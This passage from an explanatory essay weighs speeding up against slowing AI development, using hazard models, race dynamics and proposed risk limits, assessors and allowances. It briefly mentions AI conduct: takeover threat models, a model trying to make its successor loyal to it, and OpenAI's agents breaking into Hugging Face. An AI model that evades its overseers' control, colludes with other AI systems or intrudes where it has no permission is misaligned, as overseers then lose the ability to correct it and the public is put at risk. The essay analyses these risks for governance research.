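Trammell and Aschenbrenner also limit their result to an acceleration that moves everything relevant to risk forward together, so that vaccines arrive earlier along with engineered viruses. AI companies speed up something narrower. The commentary Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration* ignores this limit and applies the result directly to AI. It argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty shortens exposure to AI's risks, and ends by suggesting that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all."

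In an invented example, AI and the defences against it both start at level 1 and rise by one level a year until they reach 10. The yearly hazard is 1 percent times the ratio of AI's level to the defences' level. If both rise at the same speed, the ratio stays at 1. If AI alone doubles its speed, it reaches level 10 after four and a half years, when the defences are only at 5.5, and they take another four and a half years to catch up.

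| | Cumulative hazard until both reach level 10 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 0.090 | 8.6% |
| Both twice as fast | 0.045 | 4.4% |
| Only AI twice as fast | 0.133 | 12.4% |
| Only the defences twice as fast | 0.063 | 6.1% |

Speeding up everything halves the hazard, but speeding up AI alone raises it by almost half. The last row shows that the world can also reduce its risk without reaching advanced AI sooner. Researchers call this differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies or slowing dangerous ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that if transformative AI could be close, several years of differential technological development might be quite valuable. The paper also restates the argument for hurrying through the dangerous years, and finds it counterintuitive but possible in some scenarios.

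Defenders of fast AI progress can fairly reply that AI is a general technology that will also improve the defences. In the example, faster AI progress would make the defences improve faster too. The disagreement is then about how closely the defences follow AI, which the economic model can't settle because it assumes that the two move together.

### Does a safe period follow?

Many people who worry about extinction believe in a "time of perils", a dangerous age after which humanity will be secure. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that they have mostly asserted this without a strong defence, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that the earlier literature has this gap. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, introduces another of Thorstad's papers, in which he disputes that even small reductions in existential risk have astronomical value.

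Removing risk now is worth much more if a safe period follows. If the hazard stays at 1 percent a year forever, humanity can expect about 100 more years. Removing the risk for one year then adds a 1 percent chance of getting those 100 years, which is worth one extra year. If the hazard instead dropped to zero next year, removing this year's risk would add a 1 percent chance of an unlimited future.

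A world that never becomes safe has no chance of long-run survival at any pace. Speed can't raise its total risk, which is already 100 percent, but it can bring the catastrophe forward. A world that stopped at a risk of 0.1 percent a year could expect to last about 1,000 more years, compared with about 100 if it hurried on to a permanent 1 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten life expectancy in this way when γ is below 1.

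They answer Thorstad with the Kuznets curve, which gives a reason to expect the safe period that earlier writers had only hoped for. Thorstad criticized the model in an earlier draft of their paper, and they believe the current version avoids the problem. The curve is better than an assertion, but it replaces the doubt about a safe period with doubts about γ, about how much safety money can buy, and about whether anyone will buy it. The last doubt looks serious for the reasons given above.

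A more modest defence is that the safe period doesn't have to be likely. If there is any chance of an arrangement under which the hazard falls towards zero, almost all of the long-run future lies in the worlds where people find it, so people who care about that future should plan for those worlds. This supports looking for such an arrangement more than it supports haste, since a world in a hurry may be worse at finding one.

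A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises a different doubt about AI. The world may now be on the low early part of the risk curve, with a very high peak ahead, and the case for speeding through probably fails if the peak is high enough. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a 75 percent chance of losing control during the rapid transition to advanced AI, which is a cumulative hazard of 1.386. A world that stayed on the low part of the curve, at 0.1 percent a year, would take almost 1,400 years to accumulate the same hazard.

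A high peak is consistent with the formula, since crossing quickly is still better if the world has to cross the peak as it is. But a high peak also gives people a strong reason to lower it before they start, which the commenter suggests doing by spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth. The hazard ahead is so large that reducing it by less than 1 percent would offset the risk of waiting ten years before the hazard starts to rise.

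### Would advanced AI end the other dangers?

The general case for speed has three versions specific to AI. One is that a superintelligent AI could prevent most other catastrophes, so every year of delay leaves the world exposed to them. Of these, McAleese worries most about catastrophes from technologies that don't exist yet, especially in synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). He concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the other risks combined, and to raise it if the risk from AI is comparatively low.

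Bringing AI forward replaces some years before its arrival with the same number of years after it. If the arrival goes well, the hazard it saves is

years gained × (yearly hazard before − yearly hazard after)

If other dangers carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year before AI arrives and none afterward, bringing its arrival forward by ten years removes about one percentage point of risk. If AI only halves those dangers, the reduction is half a point. If AI makes biological weapons easier to build before it makes them easier to stop, the first years after it arrives could be more dangerous than the years before, and an earlier arrival would bring that period forward without reducing the risk.

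Higher estimates don't change this conclusion much. The 1.85 percent per decade that Shulman and Thornley start from covers existential risk in general. Even if none of it came from AI, speeding up AI by a decade would avoid less than two percentage points of risk, and developing it somewhat less carefully could easily add more than that.

The argument also needs the other dangers to keep growing while AI development is delayed. If the worst biological technologies depend on advanced AI to design them, slowing AI delays those too. The argument is strongest for dangers that would come even if AI were slowed, such as nuclear war, and for threats that an ordinary vaccine or treaty couldn't handle. People can work on other dangers directly, without waiting for a superintelligence.

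### Accumulated hardware

A second argument is that pausing AI increases the danger later. Bostrom warns that progress could jump when a pause ends. Researchers call the computing power that accumulates during a pause a hardware overhang, and McAleese lists it among the factors that could increase the risk from AI.

Gan's model can be used to calculate the size of the jump. Computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year, which in one version of the model doubles the speed of research. At full speed, the transition from automated programming to AI that outclasses top experts takes 18 months. If a company stopped for a year and then resumed with the same share of its computing power, it would finish about 11 months after resuming. The pause would delay the end of the transition by only about five months, and people would have less time to adjust to each new level of capability.

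A leap in progress afterwards is a real drawback of a badly designed pause, but only if fast progress is dangerous in itself, meaning that ζ is above 1 or that protection needs time. If the hazard depended only on the level of technology, a leap would be welcome because it would shorten the exposure. It is therefore inconsistent to warn of a leap after a pause and also claim that a faster passage is generally safer.

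With ζ = 2, the safest way to cover a given distance in a given time is at an even pace. Suppose steady progress would take four years. Stopping for two years and then going twice as fast would double the step hazard, while going at half speed for eight years would halve it. Judged by step risk alone, the overhang is therefore a reason to prefer a steady slowdown to a stop followed by a rush, but not a reason to go faster today.

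A company could also use the extra chips to serve customers or do safety research. Gan calculates that a lab that starts a year late can follow its original 18-month path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which frees three eighths for these other uses. Whether that happens depends on what the lab wants or has to do when the pause ends. A company eager to make up for lost time would put everything back into capability, and a pause without any rule for its ending encourages this.

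Some people would instead build advanced AI early, while scarce computing power still limits how fast it can improve. This argument holds if the supply of chips grows independently of progress in AI. But successful AI attracts more investment in chips, so hurrying may add to the stock of unused computing power faster than it uses it up.

### Careless rivals

The last argument is that if careful developers slow down, someone less careful will finish first. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figures, which put the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader's best models stopped improving, the rival would need about a year to catch up. On these figures, the leader can delay somewhat without losing its lead, but not indefinitely.

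Let the leader's arrival carry a 20 percent risk and the rival's 40 percent, and assume that only the first to finish matters. A delay lowers the leader's risk to 15 percent but gives the rival a chance w of getting there first. The total risk is then

(1 − w) × 15 percent + w × 40 percent

This stays below the original 20 percent as long as w is less than one in five. If the rival's arrival carried a risk of 80 percent, w would have to be less than about one in thirteen. If the rival were no more dangerous than the leader had been before the delay, the delay would lower the risk whatever w was. So the argument depends on how careless the rival is and how much of the lead the delay uses up. A company that is far ahead can slow down with little risk of losing the race, but one that is barely ahead may lose it by delaying a few weeks.

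For speed to lower total risk, finishing first must also keep the rival's later system from being dangerous. If the leader finishes at a 20 percent risk, the rival might still launch its own system a year later at a 40 percent risk. If the two risks are independent, the total is then 52 percent. The leader's speed gains nothing unless its AI can protect the world from the rival's, or the leader's government can persuade the rival to stop.

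Gan treats the lead as a fixed limit on how late each new level of capability may arrive and leaves out the rival's choices, but in reality rivals respond. In Gan's later model of three racing companies, when one slowed, the other two slowed somewhat too, which weakens the case for hurrying. Faster progress by the leader may also push others to cut corners, and they can steal its advances if it is poorly protected. Faster, please! reports that Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote the paper that makes the best case for speed, considers security at American labs inadequate and warns that they could lose key research to China. He also thinks that racing through an explosion in AI capabilities because of international competition would create extreme risks.

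Better security would give the leader more time without requiring anyone to slow down, because a rival that can't steal the leader's models has to develop its own. An agreement binding both sides would give even more time, if each could check that the other was complying. If neither is possible and the rival really is much more dangerous, speed can lower total risk, but only to the extent that it reduces the rival's chance of finishing first.

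## What kind of limit would hold down the total?

A careful company can slow down with less fear of a careless rival if a law or an agreement binds them both. The people who draft it have to decide what to limit: the risk of each release, of each month, of each unit of capability gained, or of the whole period until the danger has passed. Suppose a company plans 20 releases over 20 months, and each adds one point to some index of capability. A limit of 0.5 percent per release, per month or per point then allows the same total risk, 9.5 percent. A fourth rule could simply set 9.5 percent as the limit for the whole period. The rules allow different totals once the company changes its plan:

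| Plan | 0.5% per release | 0.5% per month | 0.5% per point | 9.5% overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 releases, 20 months, 20 points | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Ten releases, each twice as large | 4.9% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| The original releases in ten months | 9.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| The original pace for 40 months | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 9.5% |

A limit per release gives a company reason to make fewer, larger releases, because each assessment costs money and a model with a 0.1 percent risk uses only a fifth of what the rule allows. But if a model is too dangerous to pass, the company can split it into two releases, each with its own allowance.

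A monthly limit on risk rewards finishing sooner, but a company that reaches the limit must slow down, and each extra month allows it to take more risk.

With a limit on risk per point of capability, the company gains nothing by hurrying, waiting or splitting a release. The limit is difficult to apply because someone has to measure capability in units of equal danger. It also doesn't cover the state risk from models already in use, which keeps adding up even when capability isn't increasing.

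If the company carries on for another 20 months, only the overall limit keeps the total at 9.5 percent. The company can use its risk allowance where it brings the most benefit, perhaps on one important model instead of ten minor updates. It can still use a safety gain to move faster, but only until the allowance runs out.

### Four ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes four options for the American government. Only the last limits risk directly:

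| Option | Example | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | That nobody trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research | What each company uses its chips for |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models help with research |
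| Maximum risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

The group would start with the simplest option and work towards the risk limit, which it considers best if the government can run it well. It would use only one of the two middle options. The second of these would require companies to publish their safety research, so regulators would not have to decide whether a project is really about safety. A company that used the chips meant for that research to improve its models' abilities would be sharing the results with its competitors.

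Fixed shares of computing power provide most of their extra time early, while models are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety work. A risk limit also gives companies a reason to reduce risk in ways other than slowing down. For example, a company that caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to it could reduce its risk by withdrawing that model.

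The 1 percent comes from the group's worked example, in which assessors judge that going at full speed through the 18-month transition described earlier would carry a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. They also judge that a risk limit could cut this to about 40 percent while keeping America ahead of China. Spread over three companies and 18 months, a 40 percent total comes to about 1 percent per company per month. If slowing down stretched the transition to 30 months, the same total would allow only 0.57 percent.

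If three companies each stayed at a risk of 1 percent a month, the total risk would reach 42 percent after 18 months and 60 percent after 30. These figures assume that the risks are independent, and the total would be lower if companies stayed below the limit. But 1 percent is the average in the group's example. The group would set the monthly maximum higher because it expects the later months to be more dangerous.

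The group itself calls the limit of 1 percent a month enormously high in one sense. American aviation rules allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) converts to one in 114,155 aircraft-years. That limit allows about 14,000 times as much risk per hour as the aviation rules do, and the outcome would be far worse. Even so, the group thinks companies may find it extremely hard to stay below 1 percent when AI is changing so quickly.

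### Can a government promise a ceiling and a deadline?

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a government could enforce a monthly ceiling without letting a rival catch up. The hazard at any moment is

hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

Speed is the capability gained per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both the state and step hazards described earlier. The hazard halves each time S grows by ln 2, or about 0.69.

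In Gan's scenario, a lab normally uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research. A month of this research removes 8.3 percent of the hazard from every later model. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, so if the lab used all its computing power for safety research, 20 times the normal amount, it would learn only 2.74 times as fast.

Gan calculated the 8.3 percent rather than measuring it, by working out how productive safety research would have to be to lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, which are both judgments by the AI Futures Project. The calculation represents the group's risk limit as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual rate. The pause adds only 0.018 of hazard, because the first model is not very dangerous, and cuts the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The total is 0.511, or a 40 percent risk. Because the 75 and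 40 percent are inputs, the model can't confirm either. Gan cites much lower estimates from others, including 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100 from one group of forecasters, and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers.

The ceiling in the scenario is 4.92 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The deadline allows each level of capability to arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, since a rival would need about a year to catch up. At full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling in the fourteenth month and reaches 1.20 a month at the end.

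Gan first checks whether any policy could keep both promises. Without safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety. The work therefore takes at least 17.2 months, and the lab has 30. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the lab can't finish in time, however it divides its computing power.

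Gan recommends that the lab learn first in this scenario. For 12 months, the lab uses all its computing power for safety research and doesn't advance capability. It then follows its original 18-month path. As explained earlier, a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to follow that path, so safety research gets the rest. The lab stays below the ceiling and meets the deadline if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that minimum, total risk is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. At the assumed productivity, it is 2 percent.

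Customers get nothing from the lab for those 30 months. Over five years they lose 13 percent of the value of its services. The loss is this small only because AI services become much more valuable near the end. If the government could rule out productivity below the assumed level, the lab could learn for 7.5 months and then leave 39 percent of its computing power for customers. They would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, but still about half of the value in the first two years. The total risk would be 8 percent.

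The policy depends on what researchers learn from an early model still applying to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless, learning first would require safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. Some loss seems likely if Amodei is right that the models of 2023 could have taught researchers little about today's dangers.

### A low monthly risk and a low total

Most of the safety in Gan's plan doesn't come from the ceiling. A hazard that stayed at 4.92 percent a month for all 30 months would add up to a total risk of 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. When the lab learns first, its hazard is far below the ceiling for most of the period and reaches it only at the very end. The table compares several paths, with the highest hazards in the first, third and fourth rows calculated from Gan's formulas:

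| Path | Highest monthly hazard | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed for 18 months | 1.20 | 75% |
| At the ceiling for 30 months | 0.049 | 77% |
| 12-month pause with safety research at its usual rate | 0.43 | 40% |
| 12-month pause with all research computing power moved to safety | 0.13 | 15% |
| Learning first, at 69 percent productivity | 0.049 | 8% |

The pause in the fourth row would cut the total risk by 60 percentage points but still break the monthly rule, because its hazard near the end is more than twice the ceiling. To comply, the lab would need to pause for 17.2 months, which is longer than the deadline allows.

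A ceiling can also raise the total risk. Suppose the lab slows down only as much as it must to stay at the ceiling, and safety research is half as productive as assumed. The lab then needs 25 extra months instead of 12, and the added exposure raises the probability of catastrophe to 6.6 percentage points above its full-speed level. Gan tested the rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works. The effect of the ceiling ranged from a 24-point rise in risk to a 74-point fall, while minimum shares of computing power lowered the risk every time, by 15 to 71 points. That is a reason to prefer minimum shares, though they are the cruder rule, if nobody knows how productive safety research is. But if the research produced nothing, minimum shares would raise the risk by 5.4 points, because the world would spend longer with dangerous models.

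Gan mentions only briefly that a limit on cumulative hazard would bound the total directly. A total risk limit of 10 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.105. To guarantee that limit over 30 months with a constant monthly cap, a regulator would have to hold the three companies to a combined 0.35 percent a month, or about 0.12 percent each. Learning first would reach fourteen times that cap in the last month, although its total risk of 8 percent is within the limit. A limit on cumulative hazard would permit such a plan and rule out 30 months at Gan's ceiling.

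### Who would measure the risk?

To enforce any of these limits, someone has to estimate the risk. The AI Futures Project would have the government appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access to each company that its employees have. They would estimate the risk for a coming period, because waiting for an irreversible failure would be too late. A weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company, would determine whether a company was within its limit.

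The safety record can't settle disagreements about the risk in time. Confirming with 95 percent confidence that the risk is no more than 1 percent per company-month would take about 300 company-months without a catastrophe. Three companies would need more than eight years to accumulate that record, far longer than the transition is supposed to last.

The choice of average can therefore matter as much as the evidence. If three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 5 percent, the mean is 1.9 percent, which requires the company to slow down, while the median is 0.5 percent, which lets it continue. A mean gives weight to an assessor who sees a danger the others missed, but it also lets one badly mistaken assessor stop a company.

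Assessors also have to agree on what they are estimating. The AI Futures Project points out that a takeover would involve many steps, from the moment a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre to the deaths of more than a billion people. Limits based on the earlier events are more useful because governments could still act, but the group finds those events vaguer and harder to agree on.

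Numbers do have an advantage over words like "low". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that they make it easier to find the source of a disagreement and to learn from mistakes, since a forecast that risk will rise "significantly" is hard to prove wrong. The paper applies its method to cyberattacks, which happen often enough for people to check some of the estimates, but estimates of takeover risk can't be checked that way. The outside risk reviews that companies already allow contain no numerical estimates of the kind a risk limit would need, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure anyone who makes such estimates.

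*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a measure that is easier to calculate, modelled on the safety buffers that regulators require of banks:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1 that compare each model with the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A coordinator would recalculate the product whenever more people or systems came to depend on a model, to account for the risk that wider use adds after a release decision. But if every company doubled the reach of its models, no model's score for reach would change. A regulator could use the measure to find the riskiest company but would need a fixed scale to notice that the whole industry had become more dangerous.

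### Who gets how much of the allowance?

If every company has its own limit, each new company adds to the total risk. Six companies at 1 percent a month for 18 months would bring the total to 66 percent, compared with 42 percent for three. A fixed allowance for the whole industry avoids this, but somebody has to divide it. Under a total limit of 10 percent, three companies with equal shares could each take a risk of about 3.5 percent over the whole period. If a fourth company joined, each share would shrink to about 2.6 percent, and any company that had already taken more risk than that would be over its limit.

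*CENTRY* (2026) uses similar bookkeeping for individual AI systems, though it isn't about catastrophes. It divides a system's total risk allowance among its data, hardware and models, and continually updates an estimate of how much each has used. A regulator could keep the same kind of account for each company if the estimates were good enough.

Companies could also trade their allowances, as power plants do with emission permits. A company that found a cheap way to reduce its risk could sell the allowances it no longer needed, and the total allowed would stay the same. But if assessors underestimated a company's risk, it could do more with each allowance and so outbid the others. The allowances would then go to the companies whose risk was most underestimated.

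Smaller companies fear that any slowdown will protect the leaders. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models says that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. He estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objects to a slowdown that the leading companies arrange privately. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down.

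These objections are strongest against a freeze and against allowances based on a company's current size. A limit on risk would usually slow the leaders first, because their models are the most capable. A company six months behind could keep catching up until its own models became as dangerous. The cost of assessments would still burden small companies more. A public law would avoid the complaint about private deals, but not the one about market power.

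### What happens when the allowance runs out?

Gan's formulas imply that the industry, at full speed, would use up a total risk allowance of 10 percent in about ten months and an allowance of 40 percent in about 16 months. The total would keep rising even if the penalty were the obvious one, a stop to further development, because the models already in use would still carry state hazard.

After ten months, the hazard of standing still would be about 0.011 a month. If safety research then continued at its usual rate, the hazard would fall steadily, but over the following years it would still add up to about 0.13, more than the original allowance of 0.105. After 16 months, standing still would cost about 0.10 in the first month alone. By then, a pause with the usual amount of safety research raises total risk in Gan's model, because the current models are already dangerous and there is less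 danger ahead for the research to remove. (The model assumes that the danger ends when the transition is complete. If it doesn't, a late pause looks better.)

To stay within a total limit, a regulator therefore has to stop development while some of the allowance is left for the models already in use. Otherwise, it would have to make companies withdraw those models, which would hurt customers far more than delaying the next release.

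In one version of *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme for developers to stop work when tests reveal danger, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. A shared risk allowance that also stopped every company at once would encourage companies to watch each other and share safety methods, but it would let the most careless company use up what the others had been saving.

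Companies may not believe that the regulator would stop them. Once they have used up their risk allowance, the harm from past risk-taking has either happened or been avoided, and the benefits of a small extra allowance may look worth the added risk. If the regulator grants one each time, the overall limit becomes a series of separate decisions again.

### Speed limits that move with the evidence

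A limit is more credible if the regulator will still want to enforce it later. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for such limits when nobody yet knows whether a technology is good or bad. People can learn about the technology by using more of it, which may do irreversible harm, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. The developer may know more than the regulator, and is keener to take risks because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does.

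The proposed limit is a cap on development that the regulator adjusts as it learns. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would develop the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the company to go further. Below that level, it neither taxes nor rewards the company. It raises the cap if new tests are reassuring and can leave it unchanged if they reveal a danger, but in the model no one can reverse earlier development.

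Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule guarantees society a better worst-case result than the cap, whatever the company knows and however much more it likes risk than society does. The central idea is that a company that stops below the cap has presumably learned something that makes going slower worthwhile. Since the company is more willing to take risks, any reason strong enough to slow it down is also strong enough for society. The regulator can therefore leave it free to go slower.

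If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this is also the only rule that both gives the best guarantee and leaves the regulator no reason to abandon it later. Other rules might, for example, pay a company to move up to the cap, but the regulator could later do better by removing the payment and letting the company stop early. Their previous paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), recommended a cap that changes as the regulator learns, together with a fixed tax. In the newer paper, the regulator can also learn by waiting, which is a reason to limit speed.

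The guarantee covers the company's private knowledge and its appetite for risk, but not errors in the regulator's starting beliefs. A regulator that wrongly thought the technology was probably safe would set the cap too high from the start. The rule also weighs expected benefits against expected harm and sets no maximum for the chance of catastrophe, so total risk could be high if the regulator thought the benefits were large enough.

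The same kind of speed limit remains best when the model includes time for people to make a dangerous technology safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say what the limit for AI should be, who should set it or how anyone would enforce it. They also call the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause premature in hindsight, because more powerful AI had not caused significant harm and further development had taught people a lot. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

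### Objections to pacing

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies, and warns that slowing AI could delay new medicines and economic growth. It would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and use these as thresholds. If companies crossed one, the government would encourage them to move people and computing power into safety research or into wider use of existing AI. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. This plan would avoid slowing AI for a danger that never appears, but like the capability thresholds that developers already use, it puts no limit on total risk.

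The AI Futures Project also wants to avoid creating a regulator that someone could misuse, and it concedes that its risk limit is more open to abuse than fixed shares of computing power. A government that wanted to punish a company could pressure the assessors, and the company would struggle to prove that their judgment was biased. It is easier to check whether a company used 25 percent of its chips for published research.

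*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the EA Forum, finds serious drawbacks in six-month pauses on training, taxes on AI output and bans on new data centres. It prefers a hard cap on the computing power that companies use for their own research. Such a cap would slow the discovery of better algorithms, but the reduction in total risk would depend on what the companies did with the extra time.

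The political objection is that other countries may not slow down. NPR reports that President Trump has written that "the only one that is happy about it is China". TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* says China calls the idea a "Cold War tactic". The AI Futures Project replies that slower American progress would also slow China, whose companies learn from American models and algorithms, and that America could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. The group would prefer an international agreement, which could gain years or even decades. Semafor compares the group's plan for such an agreement to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

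Without an agreement, even a perfectly enforced American limit covers only part of the total risk. If American companies kept to 10 percent and companies elsewhere added an independent risk of 20 percent, the total would be 28 percent. The AI Futures Project would tighten the American limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. Relaxing it may be necessary to keep the lead, but it would let American companies take more risk just when the risk from their rivals was growing.
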